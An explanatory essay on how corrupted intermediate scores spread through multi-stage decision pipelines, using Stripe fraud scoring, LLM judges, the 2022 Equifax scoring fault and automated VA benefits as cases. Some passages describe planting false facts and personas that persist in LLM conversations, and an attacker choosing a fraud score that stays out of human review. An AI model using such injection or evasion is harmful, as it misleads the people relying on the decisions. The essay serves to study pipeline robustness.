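# How contaminated scores spread through multi-stage AI decision pipelines

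## How scoring, approval and monitoring stages are connected

Many organisations now make routine decisions with a chain of programs, in which one program scores a case, another approves or refuses it, and a further one checks the results afterwards. Engineers call the chain a pipeline and each program a stage. A stage is upstream of the stages that use its output, and they are downstream of it. Stages usually pass on a number, a label or a verdict, any of which is called an intermediate score. A pipeline works as long as each intermediate score has the meaning that later stages were designed to use. A contaminated score looks normal but breaks this condition, because it was not derived from the facts of the case in the way those stages require.

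Card payments are a convenient example because payment companies have chained automated stages together for years and describe them in public. Suppose a customer orders headphones for 240 dollars from an online shop. A fraud model, trained on past payments, returns a risk score of 82 on a scale from 0 to 99. A large language model (LLM) receives that score with some facts about the order and either approves the payment or holds it. Some days later, a monitoring program checks the week's payments for decisions that turned out badly. The order is invented, but each stage has a counterpart in a working or published system.

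### The parts of the chain

The payment company Stripe runs a fraud system called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a page of its documentation, Radar's model computes a score in real time from hundreds of risk factors. By default a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk payments through, though a merchant whose plan includes a review queue can have a person look at them. Cut-off points like 65 and 75 are thresholds. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), which proposes a group of cooperating AI agents for payment decisions, gives the rule in general form:

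$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \text{Approve} & R(x) < \theta_1 \\ \text{Review} & \theta_1 \le R(x) < \theta_2 \\ \text{Decline} & R(x) \ge \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

Here R(x) is the risk score of payment x, and the institution chooses the thresholds θ₁ and θ₂. With Stripe's default values, the headphones order, which scored 82, falls in the bottom row. The outcome depends only on which side of each threshold a score falls, so scores of 76 and 98 lead to the same outcome, while 74 and 75 lead to different ones.

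In the running example, an LLM judge replaces this simple comparison. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines an LLM judge as a function, implemented by a large language model, that evaluates one or more inputs in a given context. Its output can be a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. Because the judge evaluates inputs in context, it can consider details of the order that a threshold could not use.

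A gate is a check between stages that can stop, correct or downgrade an output. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a system with such a gate. An LLM explains why two payments received different fraud scores, and a validator written in deterministic code compares the explanation with the recorded evidence before the system returns it. This check can catch an invented transaction detail, but it would miss a wrong score already in the record because it tests only whether the explanation agrees with the record.

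An override is a fixed rule that can set the decision whatever the other stages return. Stripe lets merchants use "allow" rules, and warns in *Fraud prevention rules* that these override every other rule and Stripe's own risk assessment. Stripe suggests adding a condition to each allow rule so that it never applies to high-risk payments. This is sensible, but it makes the override depend on the risk score again.

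The parts of a pipeline are not always connected in a single line. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) audits a pipeline that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions and contains a score, an LLM judge, a gate and an override. The score goes to the judge and also, by a separate path, to the fixed rules, so a diagram that shows the system as a series of checks would omit the second path.

Stripe's *Review payments* explains that most payments in the human review queue have already gone through, so the reviewer is usually deciding whether to refund them. The queue displays Stripe's risk level beside each payment before the reviewer opens it. If the reviewer refunds a payment and reports fraud, Stripe adds the card and the customer's email address to the merchant's block lists, so the reviewer's verdict becomes an input to later automated decisions.

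Blocked payments are harder to monitor than approved ones, because an approved payment may later be disputed, while a blocked payment leaves no outcome to check. Stripe runs experiments across its whole network to calculate the false positive rates for different risk scores, then uses those rates to estimate how many legitimate payments a merchant's rules have blocked. The experiments provide a check on the scores in general, but they offer less protection to a single merchant whose scores are wrong for a local reason, since the estimate for that merchant starts from those scores.

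### The forms in which a score travels

The simplest hand-off compares a score with a threshold. A score can also become an input to another model. Visa scores every transaction on its network and sends the score to the bank that issued the card, where Visa's rules tool uses it as part of the decision. Mastercard has a similar score, which the card-issuing platform Lithic added to its authorisation requests as a single field with values from 0 to 999 (Hu, 2023, *Network risk score available in ASA for Mastercard BINs*). A bank could feed this score into its own fraud model alongside other inputs. Training would set the score's weight in that model based on past data, and the weight would stay the same until someone retrained the model.

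An LLM receives the score as text in its prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes several ways this happens: a tag attached to a revised document, a label from an upstream stage, or the result of an earlier round in which the model evaluated its own work. The score can act as evidence even if the designer didn't intend it to, as long as it remains in the context window, the text the model processes on a given call.

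Routing is a less visible connection, in which the score determines which stage receives the case, or whether a stage receives it at all. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes an LLM agent for detecting payment fraud that sits behind a conventional model and a set of rules, which quickly screen all payments. To save time and computing cost, the system calls the agent only for high-risk or ambiguous payments. In a milder example from Stripe's documentation, a rule requests an extra authentication step when a payment is above $25 and its risk level is not normal. If the fraud model wrongly gave the headphones order a 12, a system that routes like *SR-Fraud* might never send the order to the LLM, which then could not correct the error.

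Finally, a score can persist as a stored record. Stripe writes the risk level, and on some plans the score, into the record of each payment, where other programs can read it long afterwards. Such records have oddities that a later reader could easily miss:

- When an error makes the risk evaluation fail, Stripe records the level as "unknown", and the sample record in its documentation shows a payment of this kind going through.
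- The fraud models score only the first payment of a recurring subscription, while the merchant's rules run on all of them.
- For a small subset of payments Stripe deliberately changes the reported score, so that it can measure how well its models perform.

Stripe discloses these practices, and each has a reason. But a downstream program that reads only the number cannot distinguish an altered score from an ordinary one.

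### Why the evidence stays behind

In all these forms, the result is easier to pass on than the grounds for it, partly because of engineering habit. A bare score of 82, for example, doesn't include information about the model that produced it or how other programs should use it. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems too often encode rich information as plain numbers. They wrote that in a robust system, a prediction would include both kinds of information.

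A payment system also has to approve or decline a payment while the customer waits, and a later stage that re-examined all of the evidence would repeat the work that the score was meant to save. Stripe's model uses hundreds of risk factors, but even the company's human reviewers, who have more time, see only some of the most relevant ones.

Stages can also be split between organisations. CardinalCommerce's *A U.S. Issuer's Experience with Visa's IDX Solution*, a marketing case study, describes a card issuer that could not see authentication data when authorising a payment. The issuer was more likely to decline a payment when it had too little information for a risk review. The remedy was to send it more data fields, including another risk score. By the vendor's figures, the issuer's approval rate rose from 97.36% to 98.07% of payments, and fraud among approved payments fell from 0.45% to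 0.24%. A vendor's before-and-after figures for one customer cannot establish the size of the effect, but the direction is plausible.

Sometimes the next stage receives the evidence but cannot interpret it. The cryptocurrency pipeline in *Who Makes the Decision?* gives its judge anonymous features, which are values without names to show what they measure. The audit found that the judge could decide from readable evidence, but that the score determined its decisions when the features were anonymous. The deployed judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but a larger one would receive the same unnamed features.

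### Why designers count each stage as a safeguard

Designers treat an additional stage as additional protection, and Stripe calls human review "an extra layer of fraud protection". How much protection it adds depends on whether the stages miss different cases. Suppose the fraud model misses one fraudulent payment in ten and the judge, working alone, also misses one in ten. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, only one fraudulent payment in a hundred gets past both. If the judge takes its verdict from the score, the pipeline diagram looks the same, but the judge misses the same payments as the model and one in ten still gets through.

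Testing each stage in isolation does not reveal the difference either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. One reason they give is that each agent has only part of the information. They add that having several agents vote can correct individual errors, so the designers' hope has some basis.

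*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests a question-answering chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the outcome and gives the final answer. On 127 programming questions, a simple version of the chain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three roles scored 99.21%. Replacing only the critic with OpenAI's older GPT-4o reduced accuracy to 71.65%, close to the 69.29% that GPT-4o achieved alone. The extra check had mostly undone correct work. With a structured hand-off, which validated each output and passed it on in a consistent format, the same combination of models reached 98.43%. On a set of standardised exam questions, changing the critic in the simple chain lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These results come from multiple-choice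 questions and models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for payment approval in late 2026. They do show that an added stage can reduce accuracy, and that its effect depends on the task and the form of the hand-off.

### Earlier warnings from machine learning

Researchers were concerned about such chains before LLM judges existed. Sculley and colleagues at Google borrowed the software term "technical debt", which refers to the extra work that building something quickly creates later. One source of debt they describe is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Suppose the shop's marketing team starts using stored fraud scores to decide which customers get a discount. The next update to the fraud model will then change the discounts without the fraud team knowing.

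"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes correction cascades. A team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model that takes the first model's output and corrects it. Another team then builds a further correction on top of that one. Eventually, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, because the models above it have adapted to its faults. The same thing can happen with a single input. If a score was badly calibrated and a downstream model learned to compensate, fixing the score without notice will make the downstream model's output worse.

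Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, studied problems further upstream, in the data used to build models. They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, working in fields such as health, credit and road safety. They defined "data cascades" as compounding events in which problems with data cause harm downstream. Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. In one example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when small specks of dust appeared on the images. Some cascades took two to three years to show. Practitioners had no direct indicators of data quality, so they relied on measures such as accuracy, which describe the whole system and do not locate the fault. The 92% figure is not an estimate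 for the industry, because the interviewees described their own experience and the researchers found many of them through professional networks. The study does show that experienced teams often failed to notice an upstream fault until its effects had spread.

### What language models changed

An LLM stage takes in a score differently from these earlier systems. A conventional model multiplies the score by a learned weight, or splits on it in a decision tree, and an engineer can examine how it does so. An LLM processes "risk score: 82" as words among other words, and no setting fixes how much they count, so the prompt's wording helps determine the score's influence. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, the pipeline's own prompt instructs the judge to match its verdict to a risk tier derived from the score, whereas an alternative prompt that the auditors tested describes the score as an uncertain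 estimate. Making a similar change in a conventional pipeline would have meant retraining a model or rewriting a rule.

LLM stages can also appear to explain their decisions. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) places an LLM agent after a fixed fraud classifier. The agent can look up transaction details, explanations of the classifier's output, links to other accounts and similar past cases, then returns a verdict with a written rationale. This is more useful than a score alone because a human reviewer can check the rationale against the file. The paper assesses the rationale separately from the correctness of the verdict, which is prudent because a fluent rationale is not reliable evidence of what produced the decision. Reid and colleagues claimed in mid-2025 that an LLM agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent uncritically, where a human colleague might question it.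 Experiments are needed to test whether this holds.

The headphones order raises three questions. If the 82 is wrong, how does the error spread from the fraud model to the final decision? Can the judge or the monitor detect the error, and can it discount the score after seeing it? When should anyone trust a later stage's approval?

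## What makes an intermediate score contaminated

The headphones order's fraud score of 82 could be wrong because the model worked properly but misjudged an unusual order, or because a bug made it return 82 for every order that day. The score is contaminated only in the second case, but the approval stage receives 82 either way.

The definition has two parts. The score is well formed, meaning that it has the right type, lies in the permitted range and sits in the expected field, so a format check will accept it. And something has broken the process that should link it to the facts of the case. In symbols, let x be the facts of the case when the decision is due, f the scoring procedure that later stages assume, and S the set of permitted scores. A score s is contaminated when

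$$s \in S \quad \text{but} \quad s \text{ did not come from applying } f \text{ to } x$$

The second condition concerns where the score came from, so a contaminated score can still have the correct value. One way to test for a break is to change the facts and check whether the score changes. If the shop replaces the delivery address with one the customer has used for years, a working model may well return a lower score, while a program stuck on 82 will still return 82.

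### The Equifax coding fault of 2022

Equifax collects data on most U.S. adults and sells credit reports and scores to lenders and other businesses. A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated these scores. Some scoring models that depended on dates then began to use a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer finance. The Bureau found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live system.

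The fault affected the models' inputs, called attributes, which are summary facts such as whether a borrower has ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Suppose a model counts missed payments over the past two years, but the server's date is stuck at 1 January 2022. By late March 2022, one borrower's missed payment from February 2020 should no longer count, but the stuck date keeps it in and makes the score too low. Another borrower's missed payment from February 2022 is later than the stuck date, so the calculation may leave it out and make the score too high. The real scores also moved in both directions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported.

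Equifax (2022) announced in August that it had fixed the fault on 6 April, but the Bureau's order gives 8 April. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*, the first repair was partial, and Equifax completed it by 8 April.

Published counts of the people affected range from 139,000 to about four million, largely because they measure different things. Equifax said that most scores had not shifted and that fewer than 300,000 consumers had seen a shift of 25 points or more. The Bureau, using Equifax's analysis, counted only scores that fell. It found that more than 600,000 consumers lost at least 10 points, including 139,000 who lost 25 or more. The four million figure comes from a class action and includes anyone whose score or attributes differed at all. According to Orrick's *Court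 grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), a federal court preliminarily approved a $100 million settlement of that case on 17 August 2026. Equifax denies liability.

Lenders and insurers used the scores as they normally would. The Pennsylvania Attorney General found that they had priced some loans and policies higher than accurate data would have justified. The Washington Times (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that wrongly low scores had also led to rejected applications. In a second statement, Equifax (2022) said that only a small number of consumers may have received a different decision, because lenders also consider factors such as income and existing debts. The Bureau estimated that thousands may have received worse terms. These accounts are compatible because a 25-point shift mainly affects borrowers near a lender's threshold.

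Some lenders had bought the attributes and calculated their own scores. Correcting Equifax's scores would not have corrected theirs, so Equifax also had to send them new data. Borrowers could not easily notice the fault because it did not change the information in their credit reports. Equifax notified lenders and insurers in the summer of 2022 and offered to cover the cost of adjusting their prices. Dozens accepted, though recalling decisions already made is difficult.

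The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's order of 17 January 2025 found that Equifax had failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy and had committed an unfair practice by selling the faulty scores. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying these findings. The penalty of 15 million dollars also covers long-running failures in handling consumers' disputes, so it does not measure the cost of the scoring fault (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, 2025).

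An intermediate score is judged contaminated by comparing it with the score that the intended procedure would have produced. This test works even if a score is an opinion about the future, with no true value to check it against. Equifax argued in the class action that credit scores are statements of professional judgment, unlike the facts in a credit report, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit*. The company was still able to make the comparison. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis in which it compared the affected scores with simulated ones from the corrected code.

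### Noise, poor calibration, bias and tampering

Random noise is the variation in scores that a process produces even when it is working correctly. If an LLM scores the headphones order five times, it might return 79, 82, 84, 81 and 83. Designers can measure this variation and allow for it when they set thresholds, and averaging several runs reduces it. Averaging would not have helped at Equifax, because every run on the faulty server would have used the same wrong date.

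A score is well calibrated when its values match what happens. If a model gives a group of payments an 80% chance of fraud, about 80% of them should turn out to be fraudulent. If only 40% do, the model is poorly calibrated, but it may still rank risky payments above safe ones. A conversion table can then correct the scores by replacing each value with a new one, so that every 680 changes to the same number. On Equifax's server, one borrower's 680 might have been 25 points too low and another's 10 points too high, so no single replacement would have corrected both.

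Systematic bias is harder to separate from contamination. A fraud model trained mostly on domestic orders might score foreign customers too high year after year. The intended procedure has run on the right facts, but the procedure itself is flawed. Such bias can easily do more harm than a three-week fault. The distinction matters because a biased model needs retraining or redesign, while a contaminated score needs recalculating once the broken link is fixed.

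Tampering, accidental faults, and deliberate changes with no hostile purpose can all contaminate a score. For example, to test its models, Stripe alters a small share of the scores it reports, which contaminates those scores for any program that treats every score as genuine.

An attacker differs from a fault in being able to choose the value. Suppose the headphones order is fraudulent, and a fault replaces its score with a random whole number from 0 to 99. At Stripe's default threshold of 75, a quarter of those numbers would still block the payment. If v is a possible score, p(v) the chance that the fault produces it and L(v) the resulting loss in dollars, then the expected loss from the fault and the loss from an attacker who controls the score are

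$$\sum_v p(v)\,L(v) = 0.75 \times 240 = 180 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_v L(v) = 240$$

A careful attacker would choose a number below 65, which also keeps the payment out of the elevated-risk band that a human might review. Tests that insert random errors therefore tend to understate what an attacker could do to a given case. A fault can still do more total damage, since it may affect millions of cases before anyone notices.

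### Cases that test the definition

Some of the Equifax scores that did not shift presumably came from models that used the wrong date but still produced the right number, because nothing in the borrower's history fell near the edge of a time window. The definition counts these scores as contaminated. They harmed nobody, so the class settlement is right to leave those borrowers out of compensation. But a lender making a decision in March 2022 could not tell these scores from the incorrect ones and had equal reason to distrust both.

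A correct score can also end up on the wrong record. If a program swaps the scores of two orders, both scores were computed correctly, but each is contaminated for the order it is now attached to.

The facts behind a score can also be wrong. The Bureau's order describes a second coding error at Equifax in March 2022, which duplicated debt-collection entries in 46,400 consumer files. The Bureau also found that entries deleted after a successful dispute could return when a different debt collector reported the same debt, because Equifax's rules for recognising a deleted entry required an almost exact match. A scoring model could then run perfectly and still produce a contaminated score, because the file no longer described the person accurately. It seems more useful to reserve the term "contamination" for errors beyond the ordinary level that later stages already allow for, since otherwise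 a single mistyped digit in a file would count as a source of it.

The same stale score can be contaminated in one use and not in another, depending on whether a later stage treats it as current. Stripe scores only the first payment of a subscription. If a thief takes over the customer's account six months later, the stored score is still correct for that first payment. A program that uses it to assess today's payment is using a contaminated score, but a program that reads the date and treats the score as history is not.

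A missing verdict does not contaminate a pipeline as long as it stays marked as missing. When Stripe's risk evaluation fails, the record accurately shows the risk level as "unknown". Contamination begins if a later program converts "unknown" into a risk of zero, or treats the absence of an alert as a pass. The result looks like a valid "no concern" verdict, but no assessment was made. An LLM judge can similarly return an approval after software has cut the evidence from its prompt.

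### Automated survivor benefits at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. In May 2020 it began automating decisions on claims for this benefit. The system decides by fixed rules, so it shows that contamination can occur even when no learned model makes the decision.

*Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*, published by the VA Office of Inspector General on 30 April 2026, describes a system that extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies predefined rules to the data. If a claim meets all the rules, the system writes a decision granting the benefit, authorises the payment and generates a letter to the family, in some cases without any human involvement. If a claim fails a rule, staff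 process it in the traditional way.

In one case, the VA had already recognised a veteran's hypertension, or high blood pressure, as connected to military service, but the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, which is high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A disability lawyer quoted in WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) said the system granted the claim on the basis of hypertension despite this difference. The system approved the claim within two days, and the payments totalled 22,692 dollars, according to Nieberg's *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (2026). The Inspector General noted that linking the two conditions would have required a medical opinion.

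After the rule matched the two conditions, the later stages worked from a finding that looked normal. The finding was contaminated even though the code ran without a fault, because f in the definition is the procedure that later stages assume. Payment on these grounds presupposes medical evidence that a service-connected condition caused the death, and in this case there was none. If a doctor had later found a genuine link, the finding would still have been contaminated, and the grant would have been right by accident. An engineer might object that the program did what it was written to do, which would make this a badly designed rule and therefore closer to bias, but that objection treats the programmed rule as f.

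The Inspector General's team estimated how common such errors were by sampling 160 of about 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. Half of the sample involved hypertension, because early testing had suggested a higher risk there, and the team weighted the results to represent all the grants. The Veterans Benefits Administration, the part of the VA that runs the system, criticised the report for implying that hypertension claims were more prone to error. The Inspector General replied that it had made no such finding.

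The team found errors that affected payment in only 9 of the 160 cases. Some awards rested on conditions unrelated to military service. In others, the system had not verified the claimant's eligibility, so a missing check in effect counted as a pass. With so few errors in the sample, the estimates are imprecise. The Inspector General reported cautious lower limits of 2% of decisions and $2.7 million in improper payments. Its central estimates were about 5% and $6.7 million, and the 90% confidence interval for improper payments ran from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The $2.7 million includes underpayments, such as when the system left out an allowance for a survivor who needed a caregiver, although Nieberg describes it as overpayments.

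All 160 decisions failed the requirements for describing the evidence, and most listed only the death certificate. In 145 cases, the letter omitted the "favorable findings", which are the facts decided in the claimant's favour. The Inspector General found that the evidence supported most of the grants, so WHQR was wrong to treat these defects as wrong awards in its headline, which said the glitch ruined 98% of claims. A poor letter removes information that a family or a later reviewer could use to spot a contaminated score, though it is not one itself. Spotting one matters because favourable findings bind later decision-makers unless they find a clear error, so a contaminated finding may still apply after the claim that produced it has ended.

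The department's quality checklist for automated claims focused on whether the system had extracted data wrongly, departed from its automation requirements or decided a claim incorrectly because of a defect. It gave less attention than the checklist for traditional claims to whether the evidence had been properly developed and assessed. Such a check can catch a program that breaks its rules, but it is poorly suited to finding errors in the rules themselves. Monitoring whole batches of decisions might reveal some of these errors, but one that affects only a handful of claims would barely change the totals.

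In a separate review of automated burial benefits, the VA Office of Inspector General estimated from a sample of 150 claims that 83% contained an error and that 16% led to underpayments, worth about $1.9 million. These families lost money, whereas the family in the pulmonary hypertension case gained it. One would expect faults to produce both outcomes, since they don't systematically favor either side.

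The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 20 more survivor-benefit decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. According to the office's summary page, the department had revised the checklist by July 2026, but the recommendation to fix the automation is still open. The department had set a target of 31 October 2026 for that fix.

### Automated Decision Support and the question of blame

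The department also uses Automated Decision Support, which gathers evidence for the staff who decide disability claims. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, links a sharp rise in errors to the department's growing use of automation. VA employees said that an automated tool meant to speed up claim reviews makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

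This evidence is weaker than in the pulmonary hypertension case, where investigators could point to a mismatch between one award and one death certificate. Here, the rise in errors coincided with the spread of the tool, but other changes in the same period might explain it. For example, the department was deciding claims faster. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the backlog of disability claims fell 66% between January 2025 and March 2026. Staff under pressure to work quickly may overlook evidence with or without the tool. Many new staff, more complicated claims or stricter quality reviewers could also raise the error count.

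Employees see the tool's output every day, so their accounts of how it fails deserve weight. Those accounts are less useful for measuring how often it fails, because people remember the cases that went wrong.

The claim files would provide the most direct evidence. For each error, an investigator would compare what the tool gathered with everything in the veteran's file. If the tool missed a medical record and the decision overlooked it too, the tool is a plausible cause. If the tool presented the record and the employee ignored it, the cause is more likely to lie elsewhere. The investigator would also need to examine a sample of correct decisions to learn how often the tool misses a record that the employee then finds.

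The department could also compare error rates between claims that used the tool and claims that did not. This comparison would mislead if the tool handled easier or harder claims than average, so the fairest version would randomly assign similar claims to staff with and without the tool. If offices received the tool at different times, the department could make a rougher comparison using those dates. If the tool causes errors, they should rise in each office after it arrives and stay flat in offices still waiting for it. In both comparisons, the reviewers counting errors should apply the same standard to every claim and not know which claims involved the tool.

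The results might not show clearly whether the tool or the employees caused the errors. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation that supports automating claims, told Nieberg that he expected some complacency from people who rely too heavily on automation. If so, the tool might miss no more records than an employee working alone, yet errors could still rise because employees had stopped looking for what it missed. Distinguishing complacency from a fault in the tool would require a third group of employees, who search the file themselves before they see what the tool has gathered.

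## How a contaminated score reaches the final decision

The coding fault at Equifax changed lenders' decisions for some borrowers but not others. Whether a contaminated score changes a decision depends on how the next stage uses it. A stage may compare the score with a threshold, put it into a calculation, read it as text, use it to choose what to examine next, or store it. One pipeline can use scores in several of these ways, and each passes on errors differently.

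### Crossing a threshold

Suppose a bug adds d points to every score from the fraud model, and the shop blocks payments that score θ or more. A payment whose correct score is s now receives s + d. The bug changes the decision only if s is below the threshold and s + d is not, which means that

$$\theta - d \le s < \theta$$

With Stripe's default threshold of 75, a bug that adds 5 points makes the shop wrongly block payments with correct scores from 70 to 74. The shop still accepts a payment that should score 40 but gets 45, and it would have blocked a payment scoring 90 anyway. A bug that subtracts 5 points makes the shop wrongly accept payments with correct scores from 75 to 79.

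The harm therefore depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold. If the shop's 10,000 payments in a week include 150 with correct scores from 70 to 74 and 900 with correct scores from 20 to 24, the bug that adds 5 points blocks 150 legitimate or borderline payments. If the shop also requires extra authentication at scores of 25 or more, the same bug sends 900 more customers through that step.

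An error in a score doesn't affect a threshold decision unless it moves the score across the threshold, in which case it reverses the decision. Thresholding also discards how close the score was to the threshold, so later stages can't use that information.

### Entering another model's calculation

A stage without a sharp cut-off passes on some fraction or multiple of an error. Its sensitivity is the change in its output for each one-point change in its input, or in calculus terms, its derivative. If a small error δ₀ enters a chain of n smooth stages, and stage i turns its input into an output by the function gᵢ, the error that comes out is roughly

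$$\delta_n \approx \delta_0 \times g_1' \times g_2' \times \cdots \times g_n'$$

where each derivative takes its value at the score that stage receives. Suppose a card network's score is 10 points too high. The bank's fraud model adds 0.4 points to its own score for each point of the network's, a second program multiplies changes in the fraud score by 1.5, and a third halves them. The error goes from 10 to 4, then 6, then 3. If all three stages had a sensitivity of 1.2, it would grow to about 17.

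The formula works only for small errors because sensitivity varies from case to case. Many risk models convert their result into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. On the standard logistic curve, the sensitivity is 0.25 where the probability is 50% and about 0.02 where it is 2%, so the same small input error moves the probability about 13 times as far in an undecided case as in a clear one. In models built from decision trees, an error either changes nothing or makes the result jump, as at a threshold.

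When a score reaches the same stage by two routes, the effects add. The cryptocurrency pipeline described earlier sends its score to an LLM judge and, separately, to fixed rules. If the judge passes on a fifth of any error in the score to a final risk rating, and the rules pass on three tenths, a 10-point error shifts the rating by 2 + 3 = 5 points. Hiding the score from the judge would still leave 3 points of error, enough to flip a case whose correct rating is within 3 points of the cut-off if the error pushes the rating toward it.

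### Anchoring a judge

An LLM judge has no fixed weight for the score it reads, but the score can still pull its verdict. Psychologists call this anchoring: a value seen beforehand draws a judgement towards it, even if the value is uninformative. A simple model treats the judge's rating j as a mixture of e, the rating it would give from the evidence alone, and s, the score in its prompt:

$$j = (1 - w)\,e + w\,s$$

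Suppose the facts of the headphones order would lead the judge to a rating of 20, the correct fraud score is 12, and w is 0.3. The judge's rating is then 17.6. If a bug replaces the 12 with 82, the rating rises to 38.6. A 70-point change in the score moves the rating by 21 points, so w is the judge's sensitivity to the score. Experiments on LLM judges have measured this sensitivity, but it can vary with the model, the wording of the prompt and the quality of the evidence. If the judge cannot interpret the evidence, w may be close to 1.

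### Steering which evidence is gathered

An agent that investigates payments may use a payment's score to decide how many records to check. A score of 82 might lead it to check ten records for links to fraud, while a score of 12 might lead it to stop after one. If each record has an independent 5% chance of containing something odd but innocent, such as a recent change of address, the agent has a 5% chance of finding an oddity in one record and a 40% chance of finding at least one in ten. Its report may then cite the change of address without mentioning the score that prompted the search.

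*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) measures how often bad inputs redirect a workflow. The researchers used 32 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, each with an attached file such as a spreadsheet, document, image or recording. An LLM coordinator chose which specialised agent should act next. The researchers ran 614 pairs of runs using GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, and held the agents, prompts and tools fixed. One run in each pair was clean, and in the other they damaged the information extracted from the file, for example by swapping columns, changing units or adding the misreadings that scanning software makes.

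To compare two runs, they counted the steps they would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one sequence into the other, then divided by the length of the longer sequence. If six extra steps turn a three-step run into a nine-step run, for instance, the distance is 6/9, or 0.67. Repeated clean runs differed by only 0.05 on average, so chance explains little of the larger changes. The pairs fell into four groups:

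| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same steps | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different steps | 40.3% | 39.9% |

The damaged information changed the steps in about 80% of runs and the outcome in about 55%. More than a quarter of the changed outcomes came from runs that followed nearly the same steps as the clean run. In one of these, which had a watermark on an image, the sequence of agents was unchanged, but the final answer omitted some of the fractions it should have listed. In another task, stray symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells increased the work from three steps to nine, with repeated calculations and fact checks, yet the answer stayed the same. The researchers count this as recovery because the answer agrees with the clean run's, even if that answer is wrong.

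Among the runs whose steps changed, 80.6% used different agents or tools, or used them in a different order. 37.4% ran longer, and 25.3% stopped early. Detours that ended in the same outcome used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens (units of text) as clean runs, while the silent failures used about as many as clean runs. Providers usually charge by the token, so contamination can raise costs even when the final decision is right.

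A badly misaligned table tended to disrupt the work immediately, whereas a subtly altered number could pass through extraction and cause problems only when a later agent used it in a comparison. A contaminated fraud score is more like the altered number because it is well formed. Mazhar and colleagues caution that the exact rates depend on their setup. Even with the same agents and tools, GPT-5-mini recovered by taking a detour in 48.6% of runs and Llama in 35.4%.

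### Storage, reuse and training labels

Even if the fraud team fixes its bug on Friday, that week's wrong scores remain in the payment records, and every copy has to be corrected separately, as at Equifax. A written summary is harder to correct than a number because it may contain the claim that a customer is "known to be high risk" without the score or date behind it.

A contaminated score can also become a training label, the answer a new model learns from. Suppose a bug causes the shop to block 400 legitimate payments in a month with 1,000 frauds. If the team treats all 1,400 as examples of fraud, 29% of those examples are legitimate payments. The next model may learn to give similar customers high scores even though its code is correct. The team would have to correct the labels and retrain the model, because recalculating the old scores would not repair it.

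LLM agents can store earlier messages and reuse them in the same way. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in conversations, then tested the models again after unrelated exchanges. With GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5-coder models, a planted preference still shaped all five test answers after 20 turns. GPT-4o-mini never adopted the false fact. Both Qwen models rejected it at first but repeated it in every test at turn 20.

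In three of the twelve combinations of model and content, the planted material had no effect at the start but affected every answer by turn 20. A check made right after the injection would have missed these cases. Five tests per combination are too few to estimate the rates, but they show that a delayed effect is possible. Wang suggests that models reject some false facts because they learned the right answer in training, whereas they learned no right answer to compare with a planted preference. By the same reasoning, a model has learned little in training that would contradict a wrong risk score for a customer it has never encountered.

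### Fresh errors and inherited errors

A familiar calculation estimates the reliability of a chain by multiplying the reliability of its stages. If each of four stages is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right about 81% of the time, because

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

When four stages each make independent errors and no later stage repairs them, an error at any stage spoils the final result. If the four stages instead simply copy a bad score, they add no new errors. If such a score arrives in 5% of cases, the final result is wrong in 5% of cases.

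One equation covers both situations. Let pₖ be the chance that the output of stage k is contaminated. Let c be the chance that the next stage corrects a contaminated input, and e the chance that it contaminates a clean one. Then

$$p_{k+1} = (1-c)\,p_k + e\,(1-p_k)$$

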